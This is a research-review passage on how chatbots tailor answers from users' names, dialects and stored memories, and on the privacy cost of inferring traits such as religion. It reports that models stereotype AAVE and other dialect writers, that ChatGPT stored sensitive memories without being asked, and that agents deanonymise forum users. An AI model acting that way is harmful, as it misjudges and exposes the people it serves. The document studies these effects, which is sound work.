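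Some guesses persisted even after the user stated a different identity. When users told Gemma they were White and then discussed topics stereotypical of another group, the probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. In Llama, the probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The effect on visible answers was smaller. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

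The researchers trained the probe on short introductions, so after six rounds about food and hobbies it may have partly detected the topic rather than the model's guess about the user. However, *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports an internal signal that changes with cues, and that signal tracks how far the model's recommendations shift.

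Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by adjusting their internal activity. Pushing it towards the identity that the user had stated worked well, replacing wrong guesses with the right ones. But when users had stated nothing, pushing it towards "no information" didn't stop the models from guessing, and their answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

Suppose Farid writes that his family is Catholic, then asks where to order halal food for his father's Muslim colleagues. A model with this fault could then recommend an imam for the funeral. The models in this study were small and are now old, so the strongest current ones may be better at keeping track of what a user has told them.

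### What people's own chatbots did

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the cues into the prompts. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues instead studied the answers people get from chatbots they already use. In April and May 2025, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States switched on personalisation, pasted 13 standard questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers. Each group had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

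The researchers also asked the same models some of the questions using synthetic identities. When a prompt asking for films included "Keep in mind that I am Black", GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time. It recommended the film to 6% of synthetic White users. One of the 400 real ChatGPT users, 200 of whom were Black, got that recommendation.

Most differences between real groups of users were too small to detect, but both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods. The cards it suggested to women tended to have slightly lower annual fees, and the neighbourhoods tended to have slightly lower incomes.

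The field study and the laboratory findings can both be right, because they measure different things. A laboratory test shows what a model does when it has a particular cue, while a field study's results also depend on how often real accounts contain that cue. If only one account in fifty made the user's race clear, even a model that always acted on race would tailor its answers for only 2% of accounts. Laboratory results are therefore a poor estimate of how many people receive stereotyped answers, but they can show what happens to people whose cues are clear.

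The gap also depends on the cue, because a statement of race next to the question is much stronger evidence than a name in an account's settings. Of the 400 ChatGPT users, 251 said they had given the chatbot their name, but many Black and White Americans have the same names. Pawar and colleagues found an average effect of five points for clothing. If the same effect applied to films, it would change the answers of about 10 in 200 users, which is much closer to the field result than the 94-point difference in the synthetic test.

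All the participants were Black or White Americans, so the study provides little evidence about users with Korean or Russian names, which had some of the strongest effects in the laboratory tests. It also didn't compare religions. Farid's situation is closer to the laboratory tests in one respect, because he signs his name in the same message as his question.

### What fuller memory could change

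The chatbots in the field study knew less about their users than current ones can. ChatGPT relied mainly on a list of saved facts about the user, and the list was empty for 40% of participants. OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in 2025 so it could refer to past conversations, according to *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), a report from the American think tank ITIF. In 2026, Google introduced tools that let Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube.

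In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, models inferred little about users' backgrounds from past dialogue, so a longer chat history may not reveal much. Email could reveal far more. If Farid's inbox contains a message from his father's parish priest, a chatbot that can read it has much better evidence of his background than his name.

More information about a user can also lead models to tailor answers when they shouldn't. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that 13 models' scores for avoiding irrelevant personalisation fell by an average of 45.9% when the models had user profiles and retrieved memories. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that profiles changed how 11 of 15 models performed on tests of emotional understanding, usually for the worse. But researchers supplied these profiles, so the results may exaggerate what happens in real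 accounts, as the synthetic test with *Black Panther* did. Only a new field study could show how often today's chatbots tailor their answers to a user's race or religion.

### What users want

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 1,200 Americans, again in equal groups by race and gender. Each person saw 20 of 60 possible questions to a chatbot and ticked the ones they wanted a personalised answer to. Of those asked, 66% wanted a personalised answer about what to make for dinner, 63% about how to describe their strengths and weaknesses in a job interview, and only 21% about a simple programming task. On average, people wanted personalisation for 57% of travel questions, 49% of relationship questions and 31% of legal questions. The survey had no question about a funeral, which involves family, custom and law.

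People who wanted a personalised answer usually didn't want the chatbot to consider race. Black respondents wanted it to consider their race for 16.7% of the questions, and White respondents for 11.1%. Women wanted answers to reflect their gender for 23.0% of questions, and men for 19.9%. A model that used race whenever it could would go against most people's wishes most of the time, including those of most Black users.

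Sometimes people got less variety than they wanted. When ChatGPT users in the field study asked for five cuisines to consider for dinner, the chatbot suggested both Italian and Mexican to 378 of the 387 who got a usable answer. It suggested Ethiopian food to four and Chinese food to three. For most other recommendations, Wang and colleagues report more personalisation than people wanted. That comparison is weak because they counted any suggestion outside the five most common as personalised, and a chatbot's answers vary somewhat even for the same user.

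Black respondents worried more than White respondents about generic answers (an average of 6.2 versus 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10) and about answers that stereotyped them by race (6.4 versus 3.6). Women also worried more than men about generic answers and about gender stereotypes.

Someone whom the default answers don't suit can reasonably have both worries. A Black user who turns personalisation off may get answers that fit someone else better, but if she turns it on, the chatbot may treat her as a typical member of her group. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, a term they take from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. A White man faces less of a dilemma, because an answer that ignores his background is more likely to suit him.

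The wording of the survey may have increased the worry about generic answers. Respondents were told that internet users tend to be wealthier, more educated, and Asian or White, and that default answers may target those groups. The gap between Black and White respondents was twice as large on the question about stereotyping, which included no such statement.

This difference in worry barely affected what people said they would do. More than half of each group said they would turn on each form of personalisation in the survey, so a company looking only at users' settings would not notice that some were much more uneasy about it.

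### How much control users have

Users can only correct a chatbot's picture of them if they know it exists. In the field study, 68% of ChatGPT users hadn't known about its memory feature. Among those with saved memories, 55% hadn't known. After looking at their saved memories, 91% said they would use the feature in future, but by the end of the study only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on.

Seeing the answers may have put people off, but this drop probably overstates the effect. The final question was worded differently and offered instructions for turning personalisation off. The researchers had also told everyone to turn it on for the study, so some people may just have wanted their old settings back.

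Users can't reliably check what information a chatbot has about them by asking it, either. ChatGPT told 39% of the users who had given it their name that it didn't know their name. It gave a name to 24% of those who hadn't, and that name was wrong in 15 of 36 cases.

Wang and colleagues asked the survey respondents to write their own rules for when a chatbot should personalise. The most common request, from 22%, was not to personalise for work, while 9% wanted personalisation only for work. Many rules were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required", and people's rules didn't always match the questions they had ticked. Even people who write clear rules are unlikely to include one about funerals before a death in the family.

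### When is tailoring a service, and when is it a stereotype?

The same answer can help one person and insult another. Pawar and colleagues give the example of suggesting sushi to a user called Takashi, who might welcome the suggestion or resent the assumption. PsyPost's *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious stereotypical advice* describes a similar split in a study of advice for autistic users. Some found warnings about overstimulation patronising, while others felt the chatbot understood them.

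Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a model should tailor its answer to a user's identity only when the user signals that it matters. This works for the student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black", but less well for Farid, who may not realise that he needs to mention his religion.

The strength of the evidence also matters. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorts a model's claims about a user into four kinds: those the user stated, reasonable one-step inferences, stereotypes based on group associations, and fabrications. If Farid mentions that the imam is on his way, a plan for a Muslim burial rests on a reasonable inference. If the model has only his name, the same plan rests on a stereotype, even if most Farids are Muslim. Telling him that his mosque is expecting his call would be a fabrication.

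But a stereotype can be correct, and a reasonable inference can be irrelevant to the task, so it also helps to consider how the answer affects people when the guess about them is wrong. ChatGPT recommended BLK, a dating app for Black people, to 6 of the 189 Black users in the field study. A user who doesn't want it can skip that item in the list of five. But a woman who is shown only low-fee credit cards because of her gender can't see which cards the chatbot left out, and her gender is little help in predicting which card she needs.

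By that measure, if Farid is Christian, a reply that lists the steps every family has to take and adds a line about early burial gives him one sentence he didn't need. A reply that covers only the Muslim rites would make him ask again.

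## How does a user's dialect affect a model's judgements?

Users can leave their name out of a message more easily than their dialect. People who write in dialect usually aren't trying to tell the model about themselves, and many don't notice they are using it. Dialect can affect an answer through its words and grammar as well as through what it suggests about the user's group. Tonneau and colleagues, who tested the advice models give users, found that both help explain why dialect and names change answers differently. Most other studies of dialect are about how a model judges a text's writer.

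Many of these studies use African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a full variety of English with its own grammar. For example, "I be tired" means the speaker is often tired, while "I'm tired" may be true only today. A model that rates people lower for writing in AAVE is therefore penalising them for using a different grammar rather than for making mistakes.

### One message in two dialects

Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes to dialects by playing people recordings in two dialects and asking them to rate the speakers. In the classic version, the same person secretly records both, so any difference in the ratings must come from the dialect. Sociolinguists call this the matched guise technique. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it to language models as "matched guise probing". It has four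 steps:

1. Take a text in AAVE and a version in standard American English that means the same.
2. Put each version into the same unfinished sentence, such as: A person who says "…" tends to be
3. Record the probability the model gives to each possible next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
4. Compare the two probabilities for each word, and average the results over many pairs of texts.

One AAVE tweet in the study begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version begins "I am so happy". Neither mentions race. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the score for a word x over n pairs of texts:

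q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [ P(x | AAVE text) / P(x | standard text) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "lazy" a probability of 3% after the AAVE tweet about dreams and 2% after the standard version. The logarithm of 3/2 is 0.41. If the model gives "lazy" 1% after both versions of a second tweet, the logarithm of that ratio is 0, and the average of the two is 0.20. "Lazy" is then about 1.2 times as likely after AAVE. A negative score would mean that the model links the word more closely to standard English.

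The score compares a word only with itself, so it doesn't depend on how common the word is in general and can't show whether the model would ever use it. A rise from 0.002% to 0.003% gives the same 0.41, though a user would almost never see the word.

The same method works for other judgements. The researchers replaced the adjectives with job titles, and then with verdicts in a trial.

### What the early models associated with AAVE

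Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now obsolete. They used 2,019 tweets with translations. Because people who speak different dialects often write about different things, they also tested 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect and got similar results.

The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose the five words that best described an ethnic group. The words GPT-4 linked most strongly to AAVE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead, its top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

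In all five models, the associations with AAVE were more negative than anything Americans said about Black people in those studies, including in 1933. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Americans knew they were giving an opinion about a group and may have held back. The contrast within GPT-4 is better evidence, since it comes from one model and one list of words.

The models linked AAVE most strongly to jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian, and least to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. Overall, these associations accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige. For GPT-3.5 the figure was 2%, which could easily be chance.

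In the imaginary trials, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAVE and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the researchers said that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the AAVE writers and 22.8% of the standard English writers. These gaps matter because many of the defendants differed only in dialect, but the rates themselves mean little because the models had to choose a verdict without any real evidence.

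Each of eight features of AAVE, such as "finna" for "about to", on its own strengthened the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features had a stronger effect. Neither Appalachian English nor text with random errors produced the same pattern, so the models weren't just reacting to unusual spelling.

Larger models were better at processing AAVE but had stronger negative associations with it. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, didn't help much either. GPT-3.5, which had this training, described Black people far more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3 did, but its associations with AAVE were about as negative. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that people know to look for and remove open racism, while common sets of training examples contain nothing that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

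### What newer models do

Recent models still show the effect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, by asking them yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both AAVE and standard English. On average, the models called the AAVE versions professional in tone 77 percentage points less often than the standard English versions. They also called the writer educated 69 points less often and worth hiring 31 points less often. All 19 models favored the standard English versions on all three questions.

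The first gap is the least surprising, since "professional" partly means "written in standard English" to many employers. The gap in hiring is harder to defend. The sample was small. Törnberg also made the AAVE texts by systematically applying a list of features, so real messages with less dialect might have a weaker effect.

Names had a much smaller effect than dialect, and in hiring the effect went in the opposite direction. All 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with White names, by 7.6 points on average. The average advantage for people with Black names was 3.1 points. But 16 of the 19 models rated people with Arab names as less warm. An employer who tested a model's hiring decisions with names like Farid's would find no bias against people with those names, and would miss the much larger effect of dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected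 the bias that is easiest to check, which is plausible, though the study didn't test it.

The effect varies between models. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, asked three models to choose between "software engineer" and "janitor" for the writers of 15 matched pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "janitor" for 14 of the AAVE writers and 8 of the others. Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini chose it for two in each group. When the researchers asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble, dialect made almost no difference to any model's answers.

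### German and Nigerian dialects

AAVE is tied to race in the United States, so its effect could come from race, low prestige or both. Dialects elsewhere help separate these explanations. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German. They paired 350 Wikipedia articles in these varieties with standard German translations. They gave each model both texts, labelled "Writer A" and "Writer B", and asked it to match the writers with adjectives or make decisions about them. One decision was which writer to send to a job stall for psychiatrists and which to a stall for farmworkers.

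In tasks about education, GPT-5 Mini made the stereotyped choice more than 95% of the time. Because the model had to choose, this shows a consistent preference, not that it would call most Bavarians uneducated. The preference affected speakers whom Germans don't regard as a separate race. Standard German with random errors had a weaker effect than dialect on almost every trait, so the models weren't simply treating dialect as bad spelling. Larger models were again usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

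In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) compared two Nigerian varieties that differ in prestige. Nigerian Standard English is used in schools and offices, while many people dismiss Nigerian Pidgin as "broken English". Ten open models scored adjectives for imaginary tenants, neighbours and roommates who said the same things in each variety. Negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after AAVE than after standard American English, 13% more likely after Pidgin, and 15% less likely after Nigerian Standard English. Prestige therefore seems to affect the models' judgements independently of nationality.

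Abdullah and Orji also report that models penalised Nigerian Standard English when judging neighbours and roommates. This conclusion appears to be mistaken, because they averaged the scores for positive and negative adjectives, even though a lower score for a negative adjective such as "dangerous" is good for the speaker. Taken separately, the scores for negative adjectives favoured Nigerian Standard English in all three settings, and those for positive adjectives were close to zero for neighbours and roommates.

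Some of the results for Pidgin may have little to do with stereotypes. Both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely, and "reliable" rose more than "unreliable". Pidgin was much harder for the models to predict than standard English, and the unfamiliar text may have made many adjectives more likely. For neighbours, "foreign" rose most, by 135%. In many countries that would be a reasonable guess about someone who writes in Pidgin, but a landlord's software could still use it as a reason to refuse an applicant.

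These effects are small. The scores also changed when the researchers replaced the dialects with trivial differences, such as liking red or blue, and the effects of dialect were only modestly larger. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

### Comparing two people and naming their dialect

Bias can also grow when a model compares people directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, from 1 to 5. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they usually rated the AAVE version lower on good traits and higher on bad ones, but many of the differences were small. When they saw both versions together, most differences grew. For DeepSeek-V3, they grew by about half on average. The comparison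 had less effect on some other versions of Llama.

This matters for an employer ranking applicants. It matters less for a chatbot that only has Farid's message in front of it.

In the 2024 study, models used much more favourable words when Black people were named than when the text was in their dialect. Naming a dialect doesn't have the same benefit. When Bui and colleagues replaced the German texts with labels such as "writes in Bavarian dialect", the bias was usually stronger. Naming AAVE also increased bias in side-by-side comparisons for two of the three models that Kondapally and colleagues tested, though it made less difference when the models saw one tweet at a time.

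These results are compatible if developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialect. The word "Black" may prompt a caution that "Bavarian" or "AAVE" does not. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) offer some support for this in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, though their experiment did not involve dialect. They gave models moral dilemmas and either stated a person's race and gender or made the model work them out from a logic puzzle. With the puzzle, the models switched to an option that harmed the person 4.4 percentage points more often, even when they had identified the person correctly. But outcomes were also worse for White people and men, so having to solve a puzzle may explain part of the change.

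### Judging a speaker and answering one

Most of this evidence is about judging a speaker on behalf of someone else, such as a landlord, employer or court. Farid only wants an answer, and nobody has asked the model to judge his character. A negative association with his dialect could still affect how much the model explains, how politely it writes or what it assumes he can afford, but a test of which adjectives the model associates with a dialect can't show whether this happens.

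Some studies measure how models answer the person writing. In the advice Tonneau and colleagues collected, dialect often produced a gap in average results between Black and White users, but names mostly did not. Abdullah and Orji describe a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which native speakers of ten varieties of English rated replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The raters found the replies to less prestigious varieties, including Nigerian English, more stereotyped and condescending.

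Dialect can also make a model more willing to answer. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. Some requests were in AAVE or Singlish, a variety of English from Singapore, and others began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Stating that the user was Black led to more refusals. The models almost never refused requests written in dialect. Their answers to these requests were closer to the Wikipedia text that the sentences came from, and more negative, especially about religion and politics.

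This is a partial reversal, because dialect speakers got more direct answers but less caution than other users. The cause is uncertain. The dialect requests were synthetic, and the AAVE one opened with "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which few people would type. It also asked for help, while the plain request in standard English did not. Friendly or informal wording could explain some of the difference.

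Adapting to a dialect can be useful. Someone who writes in Bavarian probably has ties to southern Germany or Austria, so a model asked about burial law, which differs between German states, could use the dialect to decide which rules to mention first. Matched guise probing was not designed to distinguish this kind of help from prejudice, since it treats any difference between dialects as an effect to explain.

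### Why neither a ban on guessing nor a question solves this

A developer could forbid a model from guessing who its users are. This would stop it from telling Farid that he sounds Nigerian, but his dialect would still be in the prompt and could affect the wording of every answer. Ullasci and colleagues tested a similar instruction, telling models to judge only what the writer had said and to ignore dialect and stereotypes. It considerably reduced the bias of Claude Haiku 4.5 but slightly increased that of Llama 3.2.

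Asking has the same limitation, because it gives the model information without changing how the model responds to the way a user writes. Suppose Farid writes in Nigerian Pidgin and the model asks, "Does the burial have to take place within a day?" His reply will settle the timetable, so the model won't have to infer it from his name or dialect. But his first message stays in the conversation, and if he replies in Pidgin too, the model has more dialect to react to.

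The choice between guessing and asking is therefore separate from dialect bias. A model that asks excellent questions could still give dialect speakers worse answers, and a developer would only find out by comparing its answers to messages that say the same thing in different dialects.

### Possible fixes and what they cost

One option is to translate each message into standard English before the model answers. The model's responses to the standard versions in the matched pairs show what a perfect translation could achieve. But translation can lose information. In one of Ullasci and colleagues' pairs, "I be tired as hell after workin all day" becomes "I am exhausted after working all day". The "be" indicates that the tiredness is habitual, which a doctor would want to know, but the translation could describe a single day.

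People make such mistakes too. Abdullah and Orji cite research showing that official court transcribers misrecorded testimony in AAVE often enough to distort the record. A model that translated a user's dialect could also misread it, and the user would lose any benefit of adaptation, including a reply in their own dialect if they wanted one.

A second option is to train the model on matched pairs, each with a dialect version and a standard version of the same text. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. When the model saw one version at a time, the gap between their scores shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. When it saw both together, the gap shrank for four traits, including rudeness and aggression, and grew for the other eight, including intelligence. Developers would also need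 good pairs for every dialect they wanted to cover, and training a model to ignore dialect completely could make it worse at adapting to dialect when that would help.

Changing the instructions is easier but unreliable. In Ullasci and colleagues' tests, another language model scored the bias in each model's answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how much more biased each model's answers about AAVE writers were rated than its answers about writers of standard English, with zero meaning no difference.

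| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Told to ignore dialect and stereotypes | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Told to reason step by step about bias | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Draft, critique and revision | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

The last method worked best for all three models. One copy of the model drafted an answer, a second looked for unsupported assumptions, and a third revised it. Running three steps for every answer costs more and makes the user wait longer. The study was also very small, and the judge may have had biases of its own.

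When it reasoned step by step, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused to choose adjectives or names for the writer. Refusing is sensible when the request is to describe someone's character from one sentence, but it wouldn't help Farid, who needs an answer whatever dialect he writes in. A developer would have to check whether messages with the same meaning in different dialects get equally complete, accurate and respectful replies.

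## What privacy does a silent guess take, and what does a question take?

A model that treated every name and dialect fairly could still intrude on Farid's privacy. He has given his first name and said that his father died, and neither is a secret. If the model infers from his name that he is Muslim, it produces information he didn't give and might want to keep from some people. How much this matters depends on where he lives. In a country that punishes people for leaving Islam, a record that Farid is now a Christian could put him in danger, even if it was only a chatbot's guess.

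*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inference from memorisation, in which a model repeats personal details from its training text. Deleting Farid's details from the training text would prevent memorisation but not inference, because the model draws inferences from his message. Researchers have paid far more attention to memorisation. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% were about memorised training data or the direct exposure of chats. The remaining 8% covered inference and two other problems.

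### What models can infer

In the best-known early test, *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight characteristics of each user, including age, income, location and place of birth. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make this manoeuvre. GPT-4 was the most accurate model. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. For place of birth, its first guess was correct 92.7% of the time. The study didn't test religion or ethnicity.

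These figures don't measure how much GPT-4 would learn about a typical user. The researchers had no survey answers from the Reddit users, so they labelled the characteristics themselves by reading the profiles. They tested the models only on the 1,066 labels they were fairly sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible labels (eight characteristics for each of 520 people). GPT-4's score therefore measures how often it agreed with a careful reader about details that the text gave away. The more worrying result is that the models did the work about 240 times as fast as people and for a hundredth of the price, so someone could profile a whole forum instead of one person.

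Newer models can work out a person's name as well as their characteristics. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and the posts of pseudonymous users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The agent identified many of these users, and few of its matches were wrong. A pseudonym may therefore not protect Farid if he writes enough elsewhere.

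Even one question from a user can reveal something about them. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), a model tried to infer one fact about each user, such as their religion, nationality or occupation, from a single question. It was right 55% of the time, but it chose from a set of plausible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses. Pagan and colleagues' results are another reason for caution about that figure, because a model given single posts did no better on religion than always giving the most common answer.

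### Hiding the cues

Removing names, places and dates from a text before sharing it makes the writer's location harder to infer, but not impossible. When Staab and colleagues did this with a commercial tool, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool removed direct references but left local phrases and other context.

Better tools look for the words a model relies on. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) had one model explain step by step how it would infer a characteristic, then had another rewrite the parts of the text that revealed it. On one set of synthetic comments, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68% to 24%. On a second set, both models were still right about a third of the time.

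For open models, the researchers could also add a string of text that made the model refuse to guess. Combined with rewriting, this reduced accuracy from around 50% to below 5%. They couldn't do this with the closed models because finding the right string requires the probabilities a model gives to each word.

These defences are for people who post in public and don't want strangers to profile them. Farid wants help from the same model that might profile him, so a refusal wouldn't help him. Rewriting his message could also remove a detail the answer depends on, such as the urgency of the burial.

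A gentler option is to make the question impersonal. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten questions no longer tied the sensitive detail to the user. Farid could ask what a family needs to arrange in the week after a death. He would get most of the same information, but the model would have no indication that his father had died that morning.

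### What users foresee

Users can protect themselves in these ways only if they notice what their words give away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short synthetic comments, each of which revealed one of eight characteristics. They rated how likely a model was to infer each characteristic. Participants recognised the one it could infer 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ratings. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

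The participants then tried to rewrite the comments to prevent the inference, and succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT given a simple instruction. The participants mostly paraphrased, which often left the clue in place. Making the clue vaguer worked better. One participant hid the writer's place of birth by replacing the name of a dish, shakshuka. Farid could similarly leave out his name, but only if he realised it was a clue.

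Once participants knew what a model could infer, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four comments they had seen, and 28% weren't concerned about any. They were judging invented comments by strangers, so they might feel differently about their own messages.

### When an inference fits its setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can be used to distinguish acceptable inferences from intrusive ones. Under this theory, a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness to get treatment. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the doctor breaks the norms of medicine, even though the information is the same.

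Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, list five features that define an information flow: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the terms on which it moves, such as consent. An inference fits this list awkwardly because Farid never sent the information. But we can still apply the theory by asking what he would expect a listener to conclude from his message, and what he would expect them to do with that conclusion.

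*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes two kinds of privacy norm. Norms of appropriateness govern which information suits a setting, and norms of distribution govern where it may go next. Suppose a funeral director infers from Farid's name that he may be Muslim and asks whether the burial is urgent. Most families would probably accept this, because the director used the inference for the purpose Farid came for. If the director sold Farid's details to a company that advertises to Muslims, that would break the norms of distribution.

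A chatbot can violate a user's privacy without passing anything to another company. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that a system with memory can do harm by moving information from one setting to another, even if the user gave it willingly and agreed to the memory feature. If Farid asks for help with a job application three months later, his religion has no place in the answer, however useful it was for the funeral.

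Users' judgements don't follow the theory closely. Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with an outside organisation. The researchers varied the recipient, its country, the purpose, the topic and the terms. Whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurance company made no detectable difference, and neither did the purpose. Only the terms mattered, meaning whether users knew about the data collection and whether the conversations were anonymised.

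The effects were small. Respondents rated the scenarios' appropriateness at an average of 38 on a scale from 0 to 100, and not informing users lowered the rating by about four points. Informing users was about as acceptable as asking for consent in advance. If the same holds for inferences, a model could reduce the intrusion by telling Farid what it has assumed, without asking him anything. But the scenarios involved sharing whole conversations with outsiders, which most respondents disliked on any terms, so they are weak evidence about a guess that stays within one reply.

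Many users also have clearer expectations of the chatbot than of the company that runs it. The disabled users interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) had detailed views about what an assistant should do with their information, but said much less about the platform behind it. Farid might be glad that a chatbot took his name into account and never consider who else could read the conversation.

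### A passing guess, a stored guess and a stated answer

The privacy cost depends on how the model got the information and how long the system keeps it.

| | Can Farid withhold it? | Can he spot a mistake? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess used for one reply | Only by hiding the cues | If the reply makes it obvious | As long as the company keeps the conversation |
| Guess stored in memory | Only by hiding the cues or turning memory off | If he checks his saved memories | Until he or the system deletes it |
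| Answer he gave | Yes, by declining to answer | He knows what he said | As long as the conversation, or longer if it enters memory |

A guess used for one reply usually takes the least privacy, but the reply can still reveal it. If the reply describes Muslim burial rites, anyone who later reads the conversation can see what the model assumed. Companies may also keep conversations longer than users expect. Mireshghallah and Li report that in 2025 OpenAI kept even "temporary" ChatGPT chats for up to 30 days. That year, Anthropic extended its standard retention period from 30 days to five years for consumers who didn't opt out of having their chats used for training.

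A stored guess can affect answers long after the conversation that produced it. Dash and colleagues studied 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. Only 4% followed a request to remember something, and ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. The researchers searched for requests using words such as "remember", so they may have missed some. OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information such as race, religion or health unless the user asked, but 54% of the users had at least one memory containing such information. Most of these memories were about health.

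Most of the memories were accurate. The language model that checked them against users' messages rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that the model couldn't access. One weakly supported memory was "User likes Nirvana", from a request for bands like Nirvana. Similarly, a request for advice on a Muslim colleague's funeral could lead to a memory that the user is Muslim, which would be a much more serious mistake.

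Farid might never discover it. Many ChatGPT users don't know that it has a memory, and a wrong label about religion could affect answers about food, family or money without appearing in them. Some users are also more likely to be mislabeled. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found that a model most often misjudged users' gender when their interests were unusual for their gender, as with a woman who searched for motorcycles and whiskey. If the same is true of religion, stored guesses will be least accurate for converts, mixed families and people who have left their faith.

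Stored information can also reach other people when a model writes on the user's behalf. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models the memories of invented users and had them answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. The memories included evidence of a religion, an illness or money trouble. A second model then read only the reply and tried to guess the sensitive fact. The study counted only tasks that didn't require that fact.

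When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the sensitive fact, but the second model still inferred it in 25% of cases. That figure is what remains after subtracting correct guesses made when the memory held no such evidence. The clues for Muslim users included requests for a halal meal and a quiet place to pray. The test was strict, because the second model had three guesses and the researchers counted a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact. Even so, an assistant writing to Farid's employer about taking leave could reveal his religion without mentioning it.

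### What a question changes

If the model asks, Farid can answer, decline or say only what the task requires. A silent guess doesn't give him that choice. Many people would probably answer. In a survey of 267 American chatbot users (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, *From Awareness to Practice*), 19% were hesitant to share their religion and 12% their race, compared with 95% for credit card numbers. But the sample was young and well educated, and members of a persecuted minority could have much stronger reasons to refuse. People who are willing to share a fact may still not want a model to guess it, and some people find the question itself unpleasant.

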